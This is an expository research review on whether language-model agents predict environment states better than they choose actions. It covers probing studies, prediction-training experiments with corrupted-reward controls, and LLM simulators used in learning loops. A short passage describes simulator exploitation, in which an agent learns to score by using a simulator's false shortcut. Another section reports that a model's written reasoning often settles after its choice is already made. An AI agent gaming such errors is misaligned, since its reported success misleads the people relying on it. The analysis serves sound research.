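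A better test of whether a network uses some information is to change that information and see whether the network's choice changes. Okcu and colleagues tried this with activations from which they could predict how settled the model was on a move. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of the reasoning with those from another decision produced the intended move 20.8% of the time. Other edits might have worked better, so these results don't show that the information had no effect.

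The apparent loss of information during reasoning may also depend on which tokens the researchers probed. After reasoning, they probed only the last three tokens before the model gives its move. The grid was still in the prompt, so the model could have kept the information elsewhere. Consistent with this, Arghal and colleagues found that reasoning shifted gpt-oss-20b's activations from spatial information towards the next move.

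Arghal and colleagues also found that the model's actions were broadly consistent with the rough map they could decode from its activations. A move that looks irrational on the real grid may make sense on a slightly wrong internal map. In those cases, the model would be acting on that map, and the bad move would result from missing knowledge.

### Asking the model directly

Asking a model simple questions about its environment avoids some of the problems with probes. Okcu and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b whether neighboring cells were walls and whether a given move would hit one, so the model had to simulate a single step. They examined three decisions in which the model had tried to walk into a wall. In all three, it correctly reported that the direction was blocked.

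Three failures picked for illustration can't show how common the problem is. The question about the wall also points the model to the relevant fact. The model may have been able to work out that fact when asked without having computed it when choosing a move.

A larger test followed 46 decisions sentence by sentence. At each point, the researchers forced the model to pick a move and asked it six questions about the four neighboring cells, the key and the door. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 161 cases, the model switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct.

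A model can therefore abandon a good move without losing track of its immediate surroundings. However, the six facts don't determine the best move. A model that knows about every neighboring wall might still lack other relevant knowledge, such as which corridor leads to the key.

### What written reasoning reveals

Interrupting the model in the same way also shows that its written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it decides. In a larger set of 1,276 decisions, the move the model preferred when interrupted typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. For 753 of these decisions, the researchers could identify where the text settled on a move. The preferred move had nearly always settled before that point, typically about 520 tokens earlier. Some of the apparent deliberation may therefore come after the model has effectively decided.

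This also complicates the evidence from Gemma's games, because writing down the right UCB scores doesn't prove that the scores influenced the model's choice. When the choice doesn't match the scores, the model may not be failing to act on knowledge in the ordinary sense.

The model's written reasoning affects its choice. When Okcu and colleagues replaced that reasoning with part of the model's reasoning from another decision, the model gave the move from that other decision a probability of 60% to 67%. Its original move got only 13% to 17%, although the original grid was still in the prompt.

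Inserting a single sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct had a similar effect. It changed the model's preference in at least 90% of cases where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 95%, and in 62.5% of cases where it was more certain. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. A wrong statement in the reasoning can therefore override correct information in the prompt.

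### Testing whether models combine what they know

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) is a much larger study that covers household tasks, games, customer service and other environments. It gave 18 systems the same 19,663 decision states. Each system chose an action and, separately, answered factual questions about the state, such as whether the last action had worked. Most of the systems were fast models like Jev, which write no reasoning. The study also included GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, for comparison.

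For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This is limited evidence that the models know the facts but don't use them, because a system can have the facts right in nearly every state. GPT-6.1 answered every question correctly in 94.3% of states, so about 94% of its wrong actions would fall in those states if they were unrelated to its factual errors. The actual figure was 85%. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in about 10% of the states where it had the facts right and 30% of those where it didn't, so misreading the state does seem to contribute to its wrong actions.

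Li and colleagues checked GPT-6.1's errors in three simulated environments, looking at states where the model had the facts right. Many of the actions marked wrong were optimal: 34% on ALFWorld, 64% on BabyAI and 96% on TextWorld.

More convincing evidence comes from 1,200 artificial states in which a few facts determine the right action. The prompt contains a history of events, four rules, and an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition holds, so a model that has all the relevant facts needs no other information to choose the right action.

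| What the model receives with the rules | Jev | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| History | 79.1% | 92.8% |
| History and its own answers about the facts | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Correct facts without the history | 100% | 100% |

Jev failed to use facts that it could report correctly. It answered almost all the factual questions correctly and applied the rules perfectly when given a list of the facts. It had trouble only when it had to find the facts and apply the rules at once. Adding its own factual answers to the prompt fixed most of its errors, and a short program that applied the rules to those answers was right 99.6% of the time.

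GPT-6.1 erred differently from Jev. It had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, and adding its own answers hardly helped because they repeated its misreadings. Some fast models also avoided Jev's problem, including Gemma-4-31B, which scored 99.1% from the history alone.

When there are no explicit rules, having the facts is often not enough to choose the right action. On 644 ALFWorld states, Jev chose correctly 71.6% of the time. Giving it the facts a planner would need added 5 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to its destination, added 16. Jev identified the sub-goal correctly on its own in only two-thirds of states. Part of what it lacked was a plan, which it couldn't have got by predicting the effect of a single action.

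### The likely cause of the asymmetry

These results suggest that the difficulty often lies in picking out the relevant facts and combining them. A simulator prompt makes this easier by naming the action. For example, a model only needs to check the cell on the right to predict what happens when the agent moves right. When it has to choose a move, it must work out what to check and then combine what it finds. This would explain how the same model can report a wall correctly and still choose to move the agent into it.

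The explanation fits Jev's errors well and Gemma 2's errors on the buttons fairly well, since both models had the right information but failed to combine or compare it. It fits GPT-6.1 less well, because most of that model's errors on the artificial states came from misreading the history. Such misreadings would also harm a simulator working from the same history. Longer reasoning may therefore narrow the gap between simulating states and choosing actions, though the evidence for this comes from only one reasoning model and one artificial task.

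Most of these tests also measure whether a model can identify the current state or do a calculation, which is usually easier than predicting the whole next state. A model that can identify where the walls are may still fail to predict the side effects of a software command. The evidence therefore gives more support to explanations of some bad choices than to the claim that models are good simulators. It also doesn't show whether prediction and choice depend on the same weights, which training experiments would need to test.

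## Training experiments on whether better prediction produces better action

If a model chooses actions partly by predicting their results, training it to predict better should also improve its choices. Researchers have tested this by measuring how often language models complete tasks before and after training on next-state prediction. The completion rate usually rises, but two studies from 2026 suggest that much of the increase has little to do with better predictions.

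### Rewarding accurate predictions

Both studies examine Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML), which *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* introduced in February 2026. RWML trains one network first to predict environment states and then to choose actions.

The untrained agent first attempts a set of tasks. The researchers split the record of each attempt into single transitions, each containing the history so far, an action and the observation that followed. On ALFWorld, this produced about 21,000 training transitions, and they kept 15,813 after dropping most of the easiest. The model sees the history and the action, reasons in writing and predicts the next observation.

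A separate *embedding model* then scores the prediction. It turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the similarity between the lists for the predicted and true observations is above 0.8 (the maximum is 1), the prediction gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets 0. The prediction doesn't have to match the exact wording of the true observation.

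For each transition the model makes eight predictions, and the training procedure compares them with each other. It gives each prediction an *advantage*:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight predictions earn the reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful predictions each have an advantage of 1.73, and the other six each have −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to generate the text of the successful predictions and less likely to generate the text of the others. If all eight earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

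In the next stage, the model attempts whole tasks, and the same procedure rewards successful attempts. All of this experience comes from the environment itself, not a simulator.

The table shows the share of tasks completed on ALFWorld, by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction only | 32.6% | 38.8% |
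| Task reward only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The predictions clearly improved. On ALFWorld, the share that earned the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. Because training directly optimized for this reward, two people also judged predictions without knowing which model had made them. The judges accepted a prediction only if it got everything important to the task right, and the share they accepted rose from 11% to 67%.

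The paper attributes the higher task success to what the model learned about its environment. As evidence, it reports that a control model trained on the same data, but rewarded for any well-formed answer, right or wrong, completed only 15.1% of ALFWorld tasks.

Training on next states doesn't always help, though. Training the model to reproduce the exact text of each next observation reduced its success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%. It also lowered the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge by ten points.

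### Wrong targets and coin flips

Comparing a model before and after training can't show whether better predictions caused the gain, because training also changes other things about the model. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026) tries to separate these effects by corrupting the reward. Its researchers put Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through the prediction stage in three ways, with no task reward afterwards:

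- With *true targets*, the model earned a reward for predicting what really happened next.
- With *mismatched targets*, it earned a reward for matching an observation from a different transition. After opening a fridge, for example, the "right" answer might describe a desk.
- With *coin-flip rewards*, chance decided whether a prediction earned anything.

They then gave each model 64 attempts at every ALFWorld task, with a list of legal commands in the prompt.

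| Training | Predictions correct | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| True targets | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

Training on mismatched targets made the model much worse at prediction than before, but its single-attempt success still improved 89% as much as it did with true targets. With coin flips as targets, it improved 73% as much.

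Mismatched targets carry some information that coin flips don't. They are real ALFWorld observations, so a model can learn from them what kitchens usually contain and how the environment describes things.

To measure more precisely how much the correct answers contributed, the researchers scored each group of eight predictions as usual but then shuffled the scores at random within the group. Shuffling lowered single-attempt success from 37.30% to 28.43% with true targets and from 34.55% to 31.72% with mismatched ones. Success was between 28% and 32% in all three versions where the reward was unrelated to which prediction was best (these two and the coin flips). Training with uninformative rewards therefore added 17 to 20 percentage points, and rewarding correct predictions added another 6 to 9.

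The difference of 6 to 9 points suggests that accurate prediction helps, but mainly by making success more consistent. Over 64 attempts, the coin-flip model solved slightly more tasks than the model with true targets.

#### What uninformative training changed

The untrained model had more basic problems than poor foresight. It failed to produce an executable command on 63% of its steps and spent 25% of its steps repeating cycles of actions. Training with all three rewards reduced failed commands to between 14% and 20% of steps and repetition to 2% or 3%. The trained models also weighed alternative actions more often in their reasoning. An agent that issues valid commands and stops repeating itself will complete more tasks even if its predictions are no better.

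It is less clear why a model would learn any of this from coin flips, since random rewards shouldn't push it in a consistent direction. Perhaps the training procedure's small bonus for less predictable output was enough to break up loops. The results also seem to come from one training run per kind of reward, so another set of coin flips might have had a different effect.

The coin-flip result conflicts with the control in the RWML paper, where rewarding any well-formed answer hardly helped. The difference could arise because training compares eight answers with one another. If all eight are well formed, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from, whereas eight coin flips give a mixture of rewards more than 99% of the time. The control may therefore have barely changed the model, in which case it doesn't rule out the side effects of training.

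#### Without a list of commands

The order changed when the researchers removed the list of legal commands, so that the agent had to write its own.

| Training | Failed commands | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.38% | 0.02% | 1.09% |
| True targets | 65.32% | 8.95% | 52.92% |
| Mismatched targets | 49.61% | 14.52% | 70.80% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 55.73% | 14.34% | 74.09% |

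The best predictor was now the worst of the three trained agents, largely because it produced fewer usable commands. Being able to predict an action's effects evidently didn't ensure that it could phrase the command correctly.

This reversal may be specific to the training method. The researchers also trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the next observation. Without a command list, training with true and mismatched observations led to almost the same single-attempt success, 4.77% and 4.90% respectively. Over 64 attempts, training with true observations led to slightly higher success, 44.89% against 40.15%.

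#### Other environments

Results from ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, support the same conclusion but are weak evidence. Training on true targets raised prediction accuracy from 36.67% to 71.67%, while training on mismatched targets lowered it to 10.08%. But the untrained agent succeeded in only 0.73% of single attempts, and none of the trained agents exceeded 1.65%. Over 64 attempts, the agent trained on true targets solved 23 of the 200 tasks, compared with 29 for mismatched targets and 32 for coin flips.

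The researchers also tried coin-flip training on VisualWebArena, where an agent works from screenshots of web pages. The share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 34.83% to 39.80%, a barely statistically significant difference of ten tasks out of 201.

### Shared inputs and separate outputs

A prediction stage might still prepare a model to learn more from task rewards later, which the coin-flip experiments didn't test. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without the RWML prediction stage on ALFWorld, both in settings similar to the training tasks and in unfamiliar, or *out-of-distribution*, settings.

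| Training | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 15.6% |
| Prediction only | 33.6% | 31.8% |
| Task reward only | 84.6% | 71.9% |
| Prediction, then task reward | 87.0% | 81.8% |

The prediction stage added about 10 points in unfamiliar settings but only 2.4 in familiar ones. The original RWML experiments show a similar pattern, with gains of 10.9 points in unfamiliar settings and 4.6 in familiar ones.

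To find out how the two kinds of training interact, Xu and colleagues looked at what each changed in the network. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Training adds an update to each matrix, and any such update is a sum of simple components:

update = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds one pattern to the output, u, with strength σ. Suppose one component of each update responds to a closed container. Prediction training might make that component raise the probability of "the drawer is closed" in a forecast, while policy training might make it raise the probability of "open drawer" as a command. The two updates would then share an input pattern but have different output patterns.

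The researchers tested for this by removing parts of the policy update, which is the change that task rewards made after the prediction stage. They found the 500 strongest output patterns of the prediction update, then ran the agent with only the part of the policy update that used those patterns, and again with only the part that didn't. They did the same with the 500 strongest input patterns.

| What remains of the policy update | Success in unfamiliar settings |
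|---|---|
| All of it | 81.8% |
| Only the prediction update's output patterns | 56.8% |
| Everything except those output patterns | 84.9% |
| Only 500 random output patterns | 49.5% |
| Only the prediction update's input patterns | 79.7% |
| Everything except those input patterns | 77.6% |

The policy update worked just as well without the prediction update's output patterns, and keeping only those patterns was only slightly more useful than keeping random ones. But when only the input patterns were kept, the agent did almost as well as with the whole update. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training draw on similar input features but write to nearly separate output directions.

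The agent also did fairly well without the shared input patterns, which suggests that it had learned other ways to get the same information. An agent trained only on task rewards depended more on those patterns. Removing them lowered its success rate from 84.6% to 65.9% in familiar settings and from 71.9% to 66.2% in unfamiliar ones.

This fits the evidence from model reasoning that a model can have the facts it needs and still choose badly. If a model uses the same features to predict states and to choose actions, but uses them differently, training on one task wouldn't automatically improve the other.

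This interpretation is tentative. Most of the matrices have more than 3,000 output directions, so removing 500 leaves most of the space intact. Removing them also raised success from 81.8% to 84.9%, so differences of this size may be noise. The shared input patterns accounted for 47% of the improvement on τ²-Bench, compared with 72% on ALFWorld.

Separate outputs may not be specific to prediction and action. Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern of shared inputs and separate outputs when they compared the strongest components of two policy updates trained on the same task reward, one made after prediction training and one made without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the input patterns overlapped by an average of 0.63 and the output patterns by 0.04.

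### Did better prediction cause the gains?

Training on task rewards alone made the model much better at acting but worse at predicting. Xu and colleagues measured how uncertain each model was about the words of the true next observation when it had to answer without reasoning. Prediction training reduced this uncertainty, while task rewards alone increased it above the untrained model's level. Models that received both kinds of training kept most of the reduction from prediction training.

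Two very different kinds of training, this one and training on mismatched targets, improved action while making prediction worse, so a model doesn't have to predict better to act better, at least on ALFWorld.

Better prediction could still be one of several causes of the improvement. The extra 10 points in unfamiliar settings are the best evidence for this, but Xu and colleagues didn't test coin-flip or mismatched rewards before the task-reward stage. The gain could therefore come from a side effect of additional training, such as broader exploration. Agents that went through both stages saw an average of 9.7 different states per task, compared with 8.1 for agents trained only on task rewards, although both took about 12 turns.

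The missing experiment is coin-flip training followed by task rewards. If this also reached about 82% in unfamiliar settings, correct predictions would have contributed little to the gain. If it stayed near 72%, they would probably explain most of it.

It would also need several training runs, because results from nominally the same recipe can differ widely. A model trained first on the exact text of next observations and then on task rewards completed about 80% of ALFWorld tasks in the original RWML experiments but only about 61% in Xu and colleagues' replication, a difference larger than the gain in question.

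Another of their experiments suggests that the prediction update is useful beyond providing a better starting point for later training. They merged a model trained only on prediction with one trained only on task rewards, with no further training. Success in unfamiliar settings rose from 71.9% to as much as 78.7%, depending on the merging method. This experiment also lacks a coin-flip control.

Accurate prediction may matter more in some environments than in others. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* mentions a Rubik's Cube study by Gupta and colleagues (2025), in which training on true cube states made a model's internal representation more accurate. The model gained more from later reinforcement learning when this representation was more accurate. Almost every detail of a cube's state affects which moves are good, whereas much of an ALFWorld observation may be irrelevant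 to the task.

More capable models also seem to gain more from prediction training. In the RWML experiments on τ²-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B had difficulty using what it had learned about the environment to make better decisions, while Qwen3-8B and a larger Qwen3 model improved substantially.

### Training the policy role directly

Training on task rewards has a far larger effect on ALFWorld success than prediction training. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 13.0% to 81.0%, while GPT-5, a much more capable model, completed 49.3% of the tasks with prompting alone. A prompted model's poor choices may therefore reflect a lack of practice in the environment more than a lasting weakness at choosing actions. Schmied and colleagues' button-pressing experiments are consistent with this explanation, since training on rewards made small Gemma models explore more.

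These results also cast doubt on whether Qwen2.5-7B was a better simulator than policy before training. It initially completed 13.0% of ALFWorld tasks, and its prediction accuracy was 11%, 17% or 46%, depending on the judge. After training as a simulator, it made predictions that human judges accepted 67% of the time, and after training as a policy, it completed 81% of tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable, because accuracy is measured per prediction and completion per episode. But the trained agents took about a dozen turns per task, so they must have chosen well at most of the important steps to complete that many tasks.

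Training a model to choose actions is harder in some environments. On τ²-Bench, training with task rewards raised Qwen3-8B's success rate only from 31.9% to 38.0%, well below the 59.3% that GPT-5 reached with prompting. The benchmark has only 178 training tasks, and the agent has to deal with a simulated customer as well as software tools.

#### How long a task current agents can complete

Developers now use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than in these experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how well the resulting agents act by measuring their *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal's article on the update,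 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of the leading models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

An agent can't complete a task of that length without making many good choices, or at least noticing and repairing the bad ones. Most of the experiments that compare the two roles used older models, such as GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, often with no training for the task, so it is risky to generalize from their failures. The coin-flip result may not generalize either, because random rewards helped a model that failed to produce a usable command on 63% of its steps, and a current agent may make few such mistakes.

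METR doesn't test how well the same models predict next states on the same tasks, so its figures don't show that the gap between simulating and acting has closed. The models may have become better simulators just as quickly. Time horizons, like episode success, also measure whole tasks rather than single choices.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people take, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 50% success rate is also an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about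 a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Models have also improved more on some kinds of choice than on others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. If training has narrowed the gap between prediction and choice, it has probably narrowed it most for decisions with checkable results.

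Any new comparison of the two roles should therefore use current models and give both roles similar training. A model trained as a simulator or a policy may beat one that is only prompted to play the other role, but that result could simply reflect the difference in training.

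## What happens when each role is used in a learning loop

A language model can also help train a separate agent. In a *learning loop*, an agent acts and receives an outcome and a reward, and a training procedure updates the agent so that it earns more reward. A language model can take the policy role in this loop and choose the actions, or take the simulator role and replace the environment. Its mistakes have very different effects in the two roles.

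A learning loop can be safe in the sense that it doesn't teach the learner falsehoods about the environment, or in the sense that it causes no harmful action in the real world. Suppose a customer-service agent refunds an order that the shop's rules exclude from refunds. If a language model chose that action in the real system, the shop loses money, but the database records what happened and the learner can find out that the refund was a mistake. If a language model only simulated the system and wrongly predicted that the refund would be valid, nobody loses money at first. But the false outcome enters the training data, where it looks the same as a true one, and the learner may later make the same mistake with real customers.

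Real feedback isn't perfect either. An agent learns nothing about actions it never tries, and a badly chosen reward can make a harmful outcome look good. If the shop rewards only customer satisfaction, the improper refund counts as a success. The record of what the action did is still accurate, so somebody can correct the reward later.

### How errors grow

In a *rollout*, a simulator predicts each new state from its own last prediction. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-step rollout contains no errors is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real errors are rarely independent, because one wrong state can cause more, and errors can cluster in a few difficult rollouts and leave the others intact. Many errors also don't affect the task.

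The standard bound on the damage is the *simulation lemma*, which goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* by Kearns and Singh (2002). Let V be the value that a policy earns in the real environment and V̂ the value it earns in the simulator. Suppose the simulated reward is never off by more than e_R, and the simulator's chance of moving to a wrong next state is never more than e_T. (If the environment is random, e_T is the largest difference between the true and simulated probabilities of any set of next states.) If values range from 0 to V_max, a common modern form of the bound is:

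|V − V̂| ≤ (e_R + γ × e_T × V_max) / (1 − γ)

At each step, a wrong state can change the estimated value by at most V_max, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the discounted errors over all steps. On the five-by-five grid, where V_max is 1, a simulator with γ = 0.9, exact rewards and a 5% chance of a wrong state could give a policy a value that is off by up to 0.45. A learner that picks the policy with the highest simulated value could lose up to twice that, for the same reason that a single greedy choice can lose 2e. If the task ends after one action, γ is 0 and only the reward error matters, so simulation is least risky for single decisions.

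The bound depends on e_T, the error in the worst state, but researchers usually measure average accuracy, which can be high even when e_T is large. A simulator that is always right in 95% of states and always wrong in the rest has an average error of 5%, but its e_T is 1. The average is a good guide only if the learner keeps visiting states like those in the test, and training gives it an incentive to visit different ones.

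#### Exploiting a single error

Suppose a simulator of the grid gets 99 of the 100 next positions right. Its one mistake is to predict that moving left from [0, 0] takes the agent to the goal, when that move really hits the wall. An agent that trains in this simulator will learn to use the false shortcut from the 10 cells, out of 24, where it is quicker than the real path. In the simulator, the agent would reach the goal from every cell, but in the real grid, it would walk from any of those 10 cells to the corner and push against the wall.

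*Simulator exploitation* occurs when a policy scores well by using a simulator's errors, and the gain disappears in the real environment. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so this can happen without any intention to cheat.

#### Picking the best of several estimates

A milder version of the problem arises even without training. Suppose an agent compares ten actions that are all worth 0.5, and the simulator's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest one is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The agent therefore expects about 0.65 from an action worth 0.5.

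The choice itself does no harm in this example, because the actions are equally good. But if the learner treats 0.65 as the value of the current state, the error inflates the values of earlier states too. Taking the action in the real environment corrects the estimate, because the agent receives 0.5 on average, but an agent that learns only from the simulator never gets this correction.

### Simulators of text environments

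*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated experience carries over to real environments, using five test environments. ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the text-adventure system TextWorld follow fixed rules. WebShop is an imitation shopping site, and StableToolBench is a collection of calls to online tools and the tools' replies.

GPT-4o attempted tasks in the first four environments, producing 70,000 runs in WebShop and 40,000 in each of the other three. The researchers then fine-tuned small models on these runs and on 160,000 tool calls to predict the environment's next response. A prediction counted as correct only if both the text and the reward matched exactly.

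| Environment | Best prompted model, with three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% |

Giving the prompted models more examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o improved with up to 10 or 20 examples and then mostly leveled off. With 50 examples, it reached only 64% on ALFWorld.

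The near-perfect scores depended partly on extra information. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the simulator received a description of the starting state that the agent couldn't see, including the contents of closed cabinets. The ALFWorld predictor discussed earlier had no such description and was usually wrong about new objects. A developer who wants to simulate a real kitchen or company may not have such a description.

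When the simulator lacked facts, it made them up. For example, when given a call for the bank codes of Japanese banks, it returned a well-formed list of banks that did not match the real reply, with codes such as 01234567. A learner cannot tell that such entries are false. Li and colleagues estimate that invented entries like these affect about 7.5% of StableToolBench cases.

Other errors are easier to catch. In about 10% of WebShop cases, the simulator's list of available actions stopped just after the opening bracket, an error that a simple program could detect.

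#### Replaying simulated plans

To test whole runs, the researchers had seven agents carry out tasks inside each simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The agents also acted directly in the real environment for comparison. These are the average success rates with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator.

| Environment | Acting directly | Inside the simulator | Simulated actions replayed |
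|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

In the three rule-governed environments, replayed plans did nearly as well as direct action. WebShop was harder because the simulator had to predict search results, but simulated plans there still succeeded two-thirds as often as direct action. At 79% accuracy, a ten-step rollout would be free of errors less than 10% of the time if errors were independent, so many of the errors must have been harmless.

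Li and colleagues summarize these results with a *consistency ratio*, the success rate of replayed plans divided by that of direct action. This ratio can be high even when many simulated successes are false. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 50.0% of ScienceWorld tasks inside the simulator, but only 36.6% when the researchers replayed its actions. Its consistency ratio is still 0.99, because it succeeded in 36.8% of tasks when it acted directly. At least a quarter of its simulated successes were false, and a learner trained on them would have copied plans that don't work. For training, the share of simulated successes that also succeed when replayed is more useful.

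#### Dependence on data coverage

The simulators had learned only from GPT-4o's behavior, and they were often less reliable for agents that behaved differently. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, succeeded in every TextWorld task inside the simulator, but in only 69% of them when its actions were replayed in the real environment.

To test whether more varied data would help, the researchers trained two ScienceWorld simulators on 4,000 runs each, one with runs from GPT-4o alone and the other with runs from four different models. The varied data raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. The benefit for other agents was much less clear. Among four agents that had supplied no data, including GPT-4o-mini, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but the success rate of replayed plans hardly changed (33.3% and 33.7%). The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had supplied a quarter of the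 varied data, fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

The amount of data a simulator needs also depends on the environment. Accuracy leveled off at about 20,000 runs in the rule-governed environments but was still rising at 160,000 examples on StableToolBench.

Coverage matters even more in a learning loop than in these tests, because the agent's behavior changes with every update. A simulator that is accurate at the start of training may be inaccurate later. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes this as a recurring failure of training inside language-model simulators, in which the simulated responses drift away from those of any real environment as the agent reaches states missing from the simulator's training data.

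#### Checking an action before taking it

A simulator can also check actions without supplying training data. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it. Li and colleagues therefore had the agent simulate each purchase first, buy only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise keep shopping. The table shows success rates for different limits on the number of checks. The last column comes from an earlier version of the study, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025).

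| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Checking helped every agent, but some of the gains are tiny. The test set has 200 tasks, so a gain of two percentage points is four tasks at most.

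More checks often made results worse. The 2025 version suggests that repeated checks change the text the agent reads, which pushes its behavior away from what the simulator learned. Selection could also contribute, because an agent that proposes purchases until one is approved gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly approves 10% of bad purchases and the agent proposes ten bad ones in a row, the chance that it approves at least one is 65%, assuming independent errors.

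#### Training on simulated runs

Li and colleagues also trained agents on 1,000 successful runs from either the simulator or the real environment. In ScienceWorld, the two sets were about equally useful, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The combined set was twice as large, so the improvement may have come from its size rather than its variety. The simulator's output determined which of its runs counted as successes, so some of those successes may have been false. An agent already trained in the real environment produced both sets, which probably limited the harm from any false successes.

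In a final experiment, Li and colleagues used the simulator's training task to prepare an agent. One model learned to predict next states from 1,000 runs, then imitated successful behavior, then trained on task rewards. A second model skipped the prediction stage. The first model ended with higher success in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, with a reported gain of 15% in ScienceWorld.

As in the earlier training experiments, extra training of almost any kind might account for some of this gain, and the study has no coin-flip control. That explanation seems less likely here because the other model had also practiced the format of commands by imitating 1,000 runs. This use of prediction avoids the main danger of simulators, which is learning from false outcomes, because the next states came from real runs.

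### Worlds with other people in them

In the text environments, little happens unless the agent acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied environments in which other people act too. One was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. Each player tries to capture cities and regions known as supply centers. The researchers had records of human games and a rules engine, a program that computes the exact result of any set of orders.

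The simulator had to predict the next board exactly. In one version of the test it received every player's orders, and in the other it received only the agent's own, which are all a real player knows when deciding.

| Predictor | Given all orders | Given only the agent's orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 320,000 examples | 93.8% | 24.4% |
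| Program that assumes the given orders succeed | 51.1% | 7.7% |
| Program that guesses the other orders, then applies the exact rules | – | 24.7% |

GPT-6 Sol did worse than the simple program in both columns. With all the orders given, the program's advantage came from the easy phases, in which players retreat or add units and their orders rarely conflict. In the movement phases, where units block and support each other, GPT-6 Sol got 10.1% of the boards right and the program got 4.8%. The prompt contained no map, and the model ran with low reasoning effort, so its score of 40.5% may be well below what it can do. Showing it the three previous phases raised the score to 53.3%.

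The second column shows that better knowledge of the rules can't make up for not knowing the other players' orders. The program in the last row applies the rules perfectly, but it gets those orders from DipNet, a model that imitates human players, and predicts fewer than a quarter of the boards. Training on 16 times as much data improved Qwen3-8B by 28.7 percentage points when it had all the orders, but by only 3.6 points when it didn't.

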